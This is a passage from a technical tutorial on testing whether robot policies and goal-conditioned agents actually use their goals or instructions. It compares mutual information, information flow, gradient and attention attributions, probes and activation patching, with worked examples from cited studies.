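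Strouse and colleagues used this measure to train an agent, Alice, to reveal or hide its goal. On a 5 × 5 grid, Alice had to reach either the top left or the top right corner. When given a bonus for action information, Alice turned toward the correct side on its first move. When given a penalty, it went straight up and turned only when it had to. A second agent, Bob, took about 30% longer to infer the goal from watching Alice when Alice had learned to hide it. Alice lost no reward by hiding the goal in this task, so two agents can pursue their goals equally well with very different amounts of action information.

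### Finding the states where the goal matters

The divergence at each state shows where the goal affects the action. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of each arm, an agent walks up the stem the same way for both goals and needs to know its goal only at the junction. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) call such places decision states in *InfoBot*. They trained agents to earn reward while using as little goal information as possible, then looked for the states where the agents still used it.

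Decision states are good places to swap a goal and compare actions, but averaging mutual information over a whole route can hide them. An agent might take 19 steps up the stem of a T-maze and one step at the junction. If the goal supplies 1 bit of information about the action at the junction and none on the stem, the average is only 0.05 bits per step, even though the goal completely determines where the agent ends up.

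Using less goal information can improve performance. Goyal and colleagues trained agents to find an object among nine small rooms, then tested them in larger rooms. Agents penalized for using goal information succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 44% for agents with the same network design but no penalty. Low average use of goal information is therefore not a fault if the agent still uses its goal at the junctions.

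### Guessing the goal from the final state

When goals and outcomes are images, an experimenter can't count how often each pair occurs, because almost every image is unique. A classifier can instead learn to guess the goal from the agent's final state. This is the approach in DISCERN, a training method that Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*. If q(g | s_T) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true goal g after seeing the final state s_T, then

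I(S_T; G) ≥ H(G) + E[log₂ q(g | s_T)]

Suppose there are four equally likely goals and the classifier always gives the true one a probability of 70%. The lower bound on the mutual information is then 2 + log₂ 0.7, or about 1.49 bits. The same formula gives a lower bound for any classifier, because no classifier can give the true goal a higher average log probability than p(g | s_T) does.

DISCERN's classifier picks the goal from a list that contains the true goal image and K decoys from the same pool of past observations. The resulting estimate of mutual information therefore cannot exceed log₂(K + 1) bits, or 4 bits with 15 decoys. Warde-Farley and colleagues describe training as a game in which an imitator tries to communicate a goal through its actions and a teacher tries to guess it.

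An experimenter can use the same bound on a trained agent by assigning goals at random, training the classifier on some episodes and testing it on others. But a classifier trained on the agent's own episodes could also learn the agent's consistent mistakes. If the classifier is trained on the agent that always pursues the next goal on its list, it could learn to guess the goal before the one the agent pursued, and the bound would still reach the full 2 bits. DISCERN makes this less likely by comparing the goal and the final state in a shared set of features, and by sometimes replacing the goal in training with a state the agent reached near the end of the episode.

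### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a version of mutual information that uses interventions. They compare it to tracking a river's flow with a dye, which works only if the dye isn't already in the water. Likewise, the experimenter needs a goal signal that has no prior connection to the scene. The information flow from goal to outcome is

I(G → O) = Σ_g p(g) Σ_o p(o | do(g)) log₂ [ p(o | do(g)) / Σ_g′ p(g′) p(o | do(g′)) ]

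Information flow has the same formula as ordinary mutual information, except that p(o | do(g)) replaces p(o | g). For the robot that looks only at the wall, the information flow is 0 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of ordinary mutual information.

Conditional mutual information can also be too low. Suppose a single coin toss sets both the wall color and the word, so that they always agree. The robots below then produce identical records, and I(A; G | S) is zero for all of them because the wall color already predicts the word exactly. The last column shows the information flow from word to object when the experimenter fixes the wall color and varies the word.

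| What the robot would do if word and wall disagreed | Ordinary I(A; G \| S) | Information flow with the wall fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the word | 0 | 1 bit |
| Choose at random | 0 | 0.31 bits |
| Follow the wall | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 1 bit |

The first two rows correspond to an example by Ay and Polani. The 0.31 bits can be calculated for a green room, where the word "cup" always leads to the cup and "bowl" leads to the cup half the time, so the robot fetches the cup in 75% of episodes. The entropy of its choice is 0.81 bits. Given the word, the entropy is 0 bits for "cup" and 1 bit for "bowl", an average of 0.5 bits, and the difference is 0.31 bits. The robot that stands still has the maximum flow because, in a room of known color, an observer can always infer the word from its behavior, so information flow, like mutual information, doesn't measure obedience.

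Information flow and mutual information are equal when nothing influences both goal and outcome, and random assignment of goals guarantees this. An analyst can sometimes also calculate the flow from ordinary records. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) describes how to do so with Pearl's back-door adjustment, which is the earlier formula for P(a | do(g)) with outcomes in place of actions. In the original cup-and-bowl data, word and wall sometimes disagree, so an analyst who records the wall color can estimate every term. If they never disagreed, the records would contain no information about what the robot does when they disagree. The method also fails if the analyst hasn't recorded every common cause.

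The experimenter has to randomize the goal word within each room, because fixing the scene doesn't randomize it. If people choose the word after seeing the wall, "cup" still makes up 90% of the words when the experimenter fixes the wall as green. Ay and Polani's measure with the wall fixed would then equal the ordinary conditional mutual information, I(A; G | S).

Pooling different rooms can also hide an effect. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that corresponds to a robot that fetches the named object in green rooms and the other object in white rooms. Averaged over equal numbers of green and white rooms, each word leads to each object half the time, so the flow is zero, although it is 1 bit within either kind of room. Measuring the flow separately in each kind of room before averaging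 reveals the effect.

### The ceiling on information in training data

When the scene reveals the task, even a perfectly obedient policy can't have much action-goal mutual information. Lian and colleagues express this for an instruction ℓ, an action a and an image v:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because the entropy H(ℓ | a, v) can't be negative, so an action can't resolve more uncertainty about the instruction than remains once the image is known. This limit is 0.47 bits in the cup-and-bowl data. In LIBERO's demonstrations, it is about log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, at the start of a Goal task and close to zero for Object tasks.

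The ceiling depends on how people paired instructions with images, not on the policy. Randomizing the instructions during a test raises it, because the image no longer predicts which instruction the robot will receive. With six possible targets in an Object scene, the ceiling becomes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Randomizing also lets the experimenter see how the policy responds to instructions that never accompanied that scene in training.

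Data with a ceiling near zero do not favor a policy that uses the instruction over one that uses the image, but a policy trained on such data can still learn to depend on the instruction, as base OpenVLA did on Object. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that these data prevent a policy from learning that dependence.

To encourage policies to use instructions, they added a training term that rewards the network when its action features make the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does:

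log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

On four tasks in the simulator SimplerEnv, the full method raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. Changing only the network design raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new way of training. With exact probabilities, the average of the training term over the data is I(ℓ; a | v), the mutual information between instruction and action given the image. This cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known, so it would have been zero if the images had fully determined the instructions. Either the data contained some ambiguity, or the term, which the researchers only approximate, helped in another way.

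### Why distant goals say less about the next action

Hindsight relabeling can also produce goals that carry little information about the action. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a later state gives about an action can't increase as the state gets further from the action.

Let A be the action at time t, S the current state, and S_k and S_k′ the states k and k′ steps later, with k′ > k. They assume that each action depends only on the current state, and each new state only on the state and action before it. Once S_k is known, S_k′ then gives no further information about A. Splitting the information that both later states give about A in two different orders gives

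I(A; S_k | S) = I(A; S_k′ | S) + I(A; S_k | S, S_k′)

The last term can't be negative, so the nearer state gives at least as much information as the more distant one.

The mutual information between an agent's earlier actions and its later state falls when different sequences of actions lead to the same state. Suppose a robot has to put three cubes in place and is equally likely to start with any of them. After it places one cube, the state shows which one it chose first, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information. After it places all three, the state gives no information about that choice, because all six orders end in the same arrangement. Similarly, the state gives less information about a mistake after the agent corrects it.

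The theorem may not apply to recordings of people, who often act on plans that aren't visible in the current state. Someone who intends to put a bowl on the stove might begin with a wrist movement too small to see in the next image. The final image, with the bowl on the stove, could provide more information about that movement than the next image does, because the plan influenced both the movement and where the bowl ended up.

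Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on distant goals makes policies worse at reaching nearby ones. They varied the distance of the relabeled goals in training, then gave every policy the same test, in which a planner with access to optimal routes supplied a series of nearby subgoals. Policies trained by behavioral cloning did much worse when their training goals had been farther away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, which fits the theory because their estimates of future reward also provide information about how to reach the goal.

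Policies could still do well after training on some distant goals if nearby ones remained common, and adding unrelated goals to the training data hurt every method. These results support the explanation based on information and can't be explained by distance alone. However, the researchers didn't measure mutual information in the trained networks. They used the goal Jacobian, a measure of local sensitivity that they say doesn't estimate mutual information.

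### Estimating the information in practice

The measured mutual information depends on which goals the experimenter includes and how often each one appears. If one of two goals makes up 90% of the test, the mutual information can't exceed 0.47 bits, even if the agent follows every goal perfectly. Using each goal equally often avoids this problem. Dividing by the entropy of the goals, H(G), makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of goals. If the goals all begin with the same movement, however, the mutual information between goals and actions will still be low at first.

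Mutual information between goals and actions is harder to interpret when actions are continuous. If a policy has no randomness, the slightest difference between its actions under different goals is enough to identify the goal. Suppose that five swapped instructions on Object made OpenVLA-OFT, which is such a policy, move its gripper by distances that differed by only a hundredth of a millimeter. The mutual information between instructions and actions would be log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, the maximum possible. Yet in Xie and Alanwar's tests, the policy did the scene's usual task in at least 97% of the episodes with swapped instructions on Object, so its outcomes carried less than 0.3 bits about the instruction. Experimenters can avoid counting such trivial differences by grouping actions according to their effects, such as which object the gripper approaches.

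For policies with random variation, Strouse and colleagues suggest approximating the goal-averaged policy with a bell curve, which makes the divergence easy to calculate. If both policies are bell curves with standard deviation σ and their centers are a distance d apart, the divergence is

d² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

With d = 0.5 cm and σ = 1 cm, this is 0.18 bits. With σ = 0.1 cm it is 18 bits, which is impossible because two equally likely goals have only 1 bit of entropy. The average of two well-separated bell curves has two peaks, so a single curve approximates it poorly. The approximation can only overstate the information.

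The classifier gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the goal and the final state. A high value on new episodes is good evidence that the final state contains information about the goal, but a low value may only mean that the classifier is weak. Goyal and colleagues use an upper bound. In their network, the goal can reach the action only through an internal code Z, so I(A; G | S) ≤ I(Z; G | S). A low value for this bound is evidence that the action carries little information about the goal, but the bound can also be high when the action carries little, because the network may not use everything in the code.

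Small samples create information that isn't there. If an agent ignores its goal, some outcomes will still happen to be more common with some goals, and an estimate from the raw counts treats these coincidences as information. With N_G goals, N_O possible outcomes and n episodes, the average error is roughly

(N_G − 1)(N_O − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

Even when the goal has no effect on the outcome, mutual information estimated from a limited number of episodes is above zero on average. With ten goals, ten outcomes and 90 episodes, this bias is about 0.65 bits. With 900 episodes it falls to 0.065 bits, but dividing those episodes equally among ten scenes and measuring each scene separately brings it back to 0.65. One check is to shuffle the goal labels among episodes from the same scene many times and recalculate the information each time. If the real estimate is no higher than most of the shuffled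 ones, the experiment hasn't detected an effect of the goal.

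## Gradients and attention as measures of goal use

A reliable estimate of mutual information can take hundreds of episodes, but an experimenter with access to the network can calculate from a single observation how strongly the predicted action depends on each part of the input. Researchers call this attribution. It can show where to look for a problem, but it doesn't measure whether the agent pursues its goal, and its scores can disagree with the results of goal swaps.

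### The goal Jacobian

Suppose a policy's average action in state s with goal g is μ(s, g). The goal Jacobian is the table of derivatives of that action with respect to the goal:

J_g = ∂μ(s, g) / ∂g

Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the action changes with one number in the goal. If moving the target 1 cm to the right shifts the gripper's next movement 0.3 cm to the right, that entry is 0.3. The state Jacobian, J_s, does the same for the state. Zhou and colleagues add up the absolute values in each table and calculate the goal's share of the total:

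goal share = ‖J_g‖₁ / (‖J_g‖₁ + ‖J_s‖₁)

The Jacobian is related to the divergence between policies for neighboring goals. If the goal and the action are each a single number, a small change δ in the goal moves the average action by J_g δ. Putting that distance into the earlier formula for two bell curves gives a divergence of (J_g δ)² / (2σ² ln 2) bits. The larger the Jacobian, the more easily an observer could tell two neighboring goals apart by watching the actions. But users usually switch between goals that are far apart, and the Jacobian doesn't determine how much the actions differ between those goals, so it can't replace an estimate of I(A; G | S).

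### Zero gradient, complete change

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line function that shows the problem:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a robot's goal code x is 0 for "bowl" and 2 for "cup", and its output is 0 when it chooses the bowl and 1 when it chooses the cup. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. This robot chooses the correct object for both goals, but its goal Jacobian is 1 when the goal is "bowl" and zero when the goal is "cup". Robots often have thresholds like this because they have to either close the gripper or leave it open. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of a network's internal activity, can fail for the same reason.

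A gradient can also overstate how much the goal affects the action. The policy a = 0.001 × sin(1000g) has a derivative of 1 at g = 0, but changing the goal can never change the action by more than 0.002.

The share also depends on the units of the inputs. A simple policy for reaching a position is a = g − s, which moves the gripper by the difference between its target position g and its current position s. With both positions in meters, the derivatives are 1 and −1, so the goal's share is 50%. If the software supplies the goal in centimeters, the same policy becomes a = g/100 − s and the share falls to about 1%, though the robot moves as before. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their goals are complete states, so the goal and the state have the same format. The problem remains when the goal is a sentence and the state is a camera image. Derivatives are also hard to apply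 to words, because a derivative with respect to the embedding of "cup" describes the effect of changing that embedding slightly, and no user could type the resulting input.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input g′ to the actual input g. The attribution to the i-th number in the input is

(g_i − g′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(g′ + α(g − g′)) / ∂g_i dα

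For the one-line function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The attribution is the change in input times the average gradient, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

These attributions always add up to F(g) − F(g′). If the baseline is the old goal and the scene stays fixed, this total is the change that a single-step goal swap measures directly. Dividing that change among the words of the instruction may be useful, but it adds no evidence about obedience. A blank baseline is riskier because if a robot puts the bowl on the plate by default, an instruction to do so may get a total close to zero, however well the robot follows instructions.

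### Sensitivity after training on distant goals

Zhou and colleagues used the goal's share to study the policies from their planner experiment, which did worse at reaching nearby subgoals after training on more distant goals. An ordinary test usually requires a policy trained on distant goals to reach distant goals too, so the policy may fail because the task is long, even if it uses its goal properly.

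The planner avoids this problem by separating three distances that usually change together. The researchers could vary how far ahead relabeling looks for a training goal while keeping fixed both the distance to each subgoal during the test and the length of the whole task, so the drop in success can't come from a harder test.

The researchers looked for a matching change inside the policies by calculating the goal's share at 1,024 random state-goal pairs for each distance between state and goal. Policies trained on more distant goals had a lower share at every distance, including the shortest, and for behavioral cloning the share collapsed. This result fits their theorem that distant goals give less information about the next action, and suggests that a policy that has learned to disregard distant goals also tends to disregard nearby ones.

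A low goal Jacobian is sometimes appropriate. Before a robot has grasped a cube, a small change in the cube's target position shouldn't affect how the robot reaches for it. The low values for nearby goals are more worrying, because those goals should affect the next movement.

To test whether the pattern of sensitivity affects performance, the researchers changed it through training. They started from an existing method in which a "student" policy for distant goals learns partly by copying the actions of a "teacher" policy trained only on nearby goals. They added a penalty for differences between the two policies' state Jacobians. They didn't match the goal Jacobians because the teacher receives a nearby subgoal while the student receives the final goal.

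| Simulated task | Copying actions only | Also matching state Jacobians |
|---|---|---|
| Move up to two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Move up to three cubes | 4% | 30% |
| Move up to four cubes | 0% | 3% |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 26% | 41% |
| Move one cube, with three present | 18% | 74% |
| Move one cube, with four present | 2% | 35% |

The teacher's network was smaller than the student's, but success with three cubes was still 30% when both had the same design. Penalizing large state Jacobians alone raised it to 5% at most, so the gain came from copying the teacher's pattern of sensitivity. The benefit depends on the method. Adding the matching term to a different method left success with three cubes at 3% and lowered success in the single-cube environment from 81% to 59%.

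The goal Jacobian also grew, although the added penalty doesn't include it. The experiment doesn't isolate whether the policies improved because they used their goals more. In an example with three cubes, the matched policy's sensitivity was concentrated on whichever cube it was moving, whereas the unmatched policy's was spread over all three. The large gains on moving one cube among several could therefore come from ignoring the irrelevant cubes.

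### What attention passes on

Most VLAs use transformers, networks that divide their input into tokens, such as pieces of words and patches of images. When a transformer computes an action, each action token takes in a weighted mixture of vectors from other tokens. These attention weights add up to 1. They are easy to extract and plot, but they leave out the size of the vectors. Suppose an instruction token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 1, and an image token has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 16. The instruction gets 80% of the attention but supplies only 20% of the total weighted length (0.8 out of 4).

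Jiang and colleagues used a measure that counts both, following work on language models by Kobayashi and colleagues in 2020. For action token i and input token j, they add up the weighted vectors over every layer and attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel):

e_ij = Σ A_ij v_j W

Here A_ij is the attention weight, v_j is the vector, and W is the matrix that converts the vector to the form the network passes on. Token j's share is the length of e_ij divided by the sum of these lengths over all input tokens. The instruction's contribution is the sum of its tokens' shares.

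This came to between 25.6% and 27.9% for π0.5 on LIBERO, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Jiang and colleagues conclude that instructions contribute weakly to the action. But the shares do a poor job of predicting what happens to success when a random sentence replaces the instruction:

| Policy | Test | Instruction's share | Success, right instruction | Success, random sentence | Proportion of success lost |
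|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO Goal | 25.6–27.9% | 98.0% | 11.7% | 88% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO Long | 25.6–27.9% | 92.4% | 78.6% | 15% |
| π0.5 | RoboTwin | 1.7% | 72.8% | 48.9% | 33% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO Goal | 18.5–23.4% | 97.5% | 4.0% | 96% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO Long | 18.5–23.4% | 94.4% | 59.6% | 37% |
| GR00T N1.7 | RoboTwin | 12% | 69.5% | 48.4% | 30% |

π0.5's share stayed within a narrow range on LIBERO, but its losses ranged from 15% to 88%. On RoboTwin, its share was about a seventh of GR00T's, yet it lost slightly more of its success. Random sentences can disrupt a network as well as remove information, so these losses aren't a clean measure of instruction use. On Goal, though, swaps show independently that the instruction determines which task π0.5 does, and a share of about 27% gives no hint of that.

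The instruction can be decisive even with a small share, because picking one of ten tasks takes only 3.3 bits of information, while the camera images have to guide every movement. *DERAIL* tested five policies on LIBERO with the images replaced by a flat color, and each policy's average success fell to between 0% and 1.9%. A robot that followed every instruction perfectly would need its images just as much, so it might also have a large visual share.

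Summing vector lengths also favors inputs with many tokens. If 100 image patches each contribute a vector of length 0.03, half pointing left and half pointing right, and one instruction token contributes a vector of length 1, the patches cancel out and the instruction determines the whole result. But the patches' lengths still add up to 3, so the instruction's share is 25%. Tokens also exchange information before it reaches the action, so some of the instruction's influence may travel through image tokens and be counted as visual.

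However, neither a large share nor high mutual information proves that the agent obeys the goal, because the robot that always fetches the wrong object also has to use the word.

### Attention after a goal switch

*DERAIL* also examined attention when the instruction changes partway through a task. After OpenVLA-OFT began a task in LIBERO's Goal suite, the researchers changed the instruction but not the images. In one example, the new instruction named the wine bottle instead of the cream cheese, and in another it did the reverse. Both times, attention in the last layer of the language model stayed mostly on the gripper and the old object.

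They then compared four tasks systematically. If p_j and q_j are the proportions of attention on image patch j under two instructions, the amount that moves is

½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

This measure is 0 if the attention doesn't change and 1 if it moves to entirely different patches. At the start of an episode, changing the instruction moved an average of 0.156 of the attention in the main camera view and 0.162 in the wrist view. After 24 steps of the old task, the same changes moved 0.084 and 0.074, reductions of 46.1% and 54.6%. The amount fell in all 12 ordered pairs of tasks, but these measurements are closely related because they come from one starting arrangement and one run of each task.

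The decline matches the behavior, since OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in only 12.2% of episodes after a switch at step 25. The size of the numbers is harder to interpret, because a new instruction at the start of an episode almost completely changes what the policy does on this suite but moves less than a sixth of the attention. Attention on the old object also doesn't mean that the robot is still acting on the old instruction. A robot leaving one block to fetch another has to track its gripper and avoid knocking over the first block.

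Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in π0.5 when they changed the target's name from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce". Attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up. They say this doesn't show that attention caused the failure. Something earlier in the network could have caused both the attention pattern and the failure.

### Sanity checks on saliency maps

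Much of the debate about attribution concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image with the highest scores. A map can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained network's weights with random ones in the first test and trained a network on randomly shuffled labels in the second. If a map stays the same, it can't explain what the original network learned.

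Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The object's outline remained visible after randomization, but the signs of the scores changed. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the maps from a randomized network for real explanations.

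Later work has weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that even a random network may highlight a single digit on a blank background, because the image contains nothing else. When they used tasks with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, since they never resemble each other. They also found that guided backpropagation predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than plain gradients did. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for a method, and a method that fails on simple images may still be valid.

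The shuffled-label test can also be applied to goals. Shuffling the goals in the training data removes any information they give about the action, so a sound measure of goal use should fall toward zero. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with unrelated states. The goal's share of the Jacobian fell, so this measure passes at least a partial version of the test.

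Agents that act over time raise a further difficulty, because people tend to infer the agent's strategy from a highlighted region. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks is often highlighted on the map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the gap was still there but its saliency weakened.

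Atrey and colleagues' experiment with Amidar, a maze game, is closer to a test of goal use. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. They changed it in four ways, for example by freezing it or setting it to random numbers. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The score did affect the agent, as the saliency maps suggested, but the maps couldn't be used to predict how the agent would behave when the score changed.

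*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that saliency maps usually explain an action by the current state alone and omit other causes, such as the agent's goal. In principle, the goal is easy to include by calculating scores for the goal input as well. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such scores more carefully. They add up the scores by object or input channel, compare them across training conditions and attribution methods, and pair them with behavioral tests, because the scores alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature.

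### Checking a score against goal swaps

For a goal input, the behavioral test is the goal swap. An experimenter can check any attribution score against it as follows:

1. Choose the policies and scenes, and write down what the score predicts before running anything. The prediction might be that robots obey more often in scenes where the instruction's share is higher.
2. Calculate the score from saved states at moments when the goals call for different movements. Do this under every feasible goal, because a gradient can be zero under one and large under another.
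3. Run full episodes with swapped goals from the same states, and record attempts and completions for every candidate goal.
4. Include policies for which the answer is known. One trained on shuffled goals should score close to zero. On LIBERO's Object suite, base OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT make a useful pair, since wrong instructions cost them 99% and 2% of their success.
5. Change the units of a numerical goal and adjust the network's first layer to compensate. The robot will behave as before, so if the score changes, it isn't comparable between policies with different inputs.
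6. Compare the score with obedience across policies and scenes, then examine the cases where they disagree.

Jiang and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. The last column shows how often the robot went for a newly named object that was visible and within reach, either in LIBERO's Object suite or in real-robot tests.

| Policy | Setting | Instruction's share | Went for the new object |
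|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO | 18.5–23.4% | 1.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 9.7% | 10.8% |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order of the four cases and 0 would mean no relationship. On the real robot, the policy with the smaller share followed the new instruction more often. Four cases are far too few to rule out a relationship, and all four have low obedience, so a proper check would need many more scenes and some policies that usually obey.

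## Probing and patching the goal signal inside the network

When a robot fetches the wrong object, the information about its goal may have been lost inside its network, or it may still be there without affecting what the robot does. Attribution scores can't tell these cases apart. Experimenters can check whether the information is present by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. They test whether the information affects the robot's action by using activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another.

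The cup-and-bowl robot that looks only at the wall shows why both probing and patching are necessary. Its network receives the word "cup" or "bowl", so a probe near the input could recover the word every time. But copying that activity from a "cup" run into a "bowl" run would not change the robot's choice, because the choice doesn't depend on the word.

### Reading the goal with a probe

Activations are the numbers a network calculates as it processes an input. To build a linear probe, an experimenter runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations x from one layer, and fits a formula that scores each possible goal c:

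score(c) = x · w_c + b_c

The probe predicts the goal with the highest score, and the experimenter counts its correct predictions on examples that weren't used to fit it. Probing doesn't change the network.

Jiang and colleagues probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which had rarely gone for a newly named object on LIBERO's Object suite. The probes took as input activations averaged over the words of the instruction, from the suite's ten scenes with six possible targets each. They identified the named target almost perfectly in both networks, and did so in real-robot scenes too. The policies therefore failed for some reason other than losing the target's name in this part of the network.

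This result is less surprising than it sounds. The instructions differed only in the object name, and the average included the activations at the name itself. The probe only had to tell ten sentences apart, and because each name appeared in six scenes, it had probably already seen most test sentences paired with other scenes. Accuracy was just as high before the policies had trained on these tasks, so it is weak evidence of what they learned to do with the name. A probe on the activations that produce the movements would be more informative.

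A probe can also read a faint signal as accurately as a strong one, so Jiang and colleagues measured how prominent the target was. They split the activations into 12 components and calculated how much of the variation in each depended on the scene and how much on the named target. After training on the tasks, the scene accounted for more of the variation and the target for less in all 12 components, at every layer they analyzed from the second onward. This fits the robots' behavior, but the researchers say it doesn't establish a cause.

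### Where differences between goals fade

*DERAIL* traces the goal further, into the part of π0.5 that produces actions. The researchers took two moments from a run in which the robot was reaching for a wine bottle. At step 10 the gripper was still approaching, and at step 25 it was close to the bottle. At each moment they gave the policy four different instructions, with the same images, robot state and random noise, and measured how far apart the four resulting sets of activations were:

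D = (1/6) Σ_{i<j} RMS(h_i − h_j) / √[(RMS(h_i)² + RMS(h_j)²) / 2]

Here h_i is the list of activations under instruction i, RMS is the root mean square of the numbers in a list, and the sum covers all six pairs of instructions. D is 0 if the instruction makes no difference to the activations, and 1.41 if the four lists are vectors of equal magnitude at right angles to each other.

| Where in π0.5 | D at step 10 | D at step 25 | Share remaining |
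|---|---|---|---|
| Language part, words for the object | 0.782 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Language part, final line break | 0.551 | 0.497 | 90% |
| Action part, first update | 0.250 | 0.039 | 16% |
| Action part, last update | 0.737 | 0.141 | 19% |

π0.5 generates a movement by refining random noise in ten updates, which is why the action part has a first and a last one. The line break is the most useful row for the language part. It is identical in all four instructions, so any difference there must come from the network's processing of the other words. The probes on averaged instruction words lacked this safeguard.

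Near the bottle, the language part still distinguished the four tasks almost as well as before, but the action part distinguished them much less. This matches the policy's failures after late changes of instruction. The evidence is narrow because the detailed comparison comes from one run, though a second showed a similar pattern. D measures the size of a difference, not its effect, and even a small difference can be useful. When the researchers amplified the remaining differences between actions, they restored many of the failed switches.

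### Probing for success

A network might represent how close the scene is to meeting the goal, as well as the goal itself. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes to predict this from 1,400 successful and failed episodes on the Goal suite. In a successful episode of T steps, the probe's target at step t was

v_t = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

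The last step therefore had a value of 1, and a step 100 earlier had a value of about 0.37. Every step of a failed episode had a value of 0.

The best probe on π0.5, which used activations from the part of the policy that processes images, explained 74% of the variance in new episodes of familiar tasks and 55% in unfamiliar tasks. A probe on DINOv2, an image network that never receives an instruction, did nearly as well, at 69% and 51%. Much of what these probes predicted could therefore be predicted without the goal.

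The probes could also have been using elapsed time, so the researchers compared pairs of observations from the same task and the same step. The π0.5 probes ordered 92% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled. The probes therefore weren't relying on elapsed time alone, but both observations in each pair have the same goal, so this test can't show whether the score depends on the goal.

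The researchers swapped the instruction while keeping the image fixed. As a negative control, they ran the same test on a vision-only probe, whose score did not change in any of the 14,080 pairs, so any change in the other probes must have come from the instruction. The π0.5 score did change, but the original goal scored higher than the substitute in only 53.7% of pairs. The original goal's average advantage was 0.12 for one probe, but −0.08 with a different random seed and −0.02 with a deeper layer. Drawer tasks tended to score lower with their own instruction, while rack and container tasks scored higher. The probe's score therefore depended on the goal but did not reliably measure success at it.

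The probe's training may explain this. Every observation came with the instruction the robot had been given, so the probe never had to assign a low score to a finished task under the wrong instruction. Adding mismatched examples to the training data would help show whether π0.5's activations contain the missing information.

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 16 movements that π0.5 proposed at each decision. Success at pushing a plate rose to 44.3%, compared with 26.7% for π0.5's usual choice and 33.7% for a random one. The selection program also used the simulator's reward and success check, so the gain doesn't measure the probe's effect alone. The gain also doesn't show that π0.5 uses the signal, because the experimenters' program chose the movements.

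### Activation patching step by step

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the goal and lead to different actions, such as "cup" and "bowl" in the same room.
2. Run the network on both and save the activations.
3. Run it on "bowl" again, but at one layer and position, substitute the activations from the "cup" run. Let the later layers calculate as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves toward that of the "cup" run.
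5. Repeat for other layers and positions, and also copy activations from runs with the same goal in a different scene.

The patch should be small, because replacing everything that the later layers receive would guarantee the same output as the "cup" run without showing where the goal is represented. Patching between runs with the same goal shows how much the copying itself disturbs the network.

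An early study of a maze-solving network shows why that control matters. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network has no goal input, since the cheese is part of the image. Patching the network can locate what makes the mouse pursue a visible target, but it can't test whether an agent follows a goal it is given.

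In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced these channels with values from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affected the move mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

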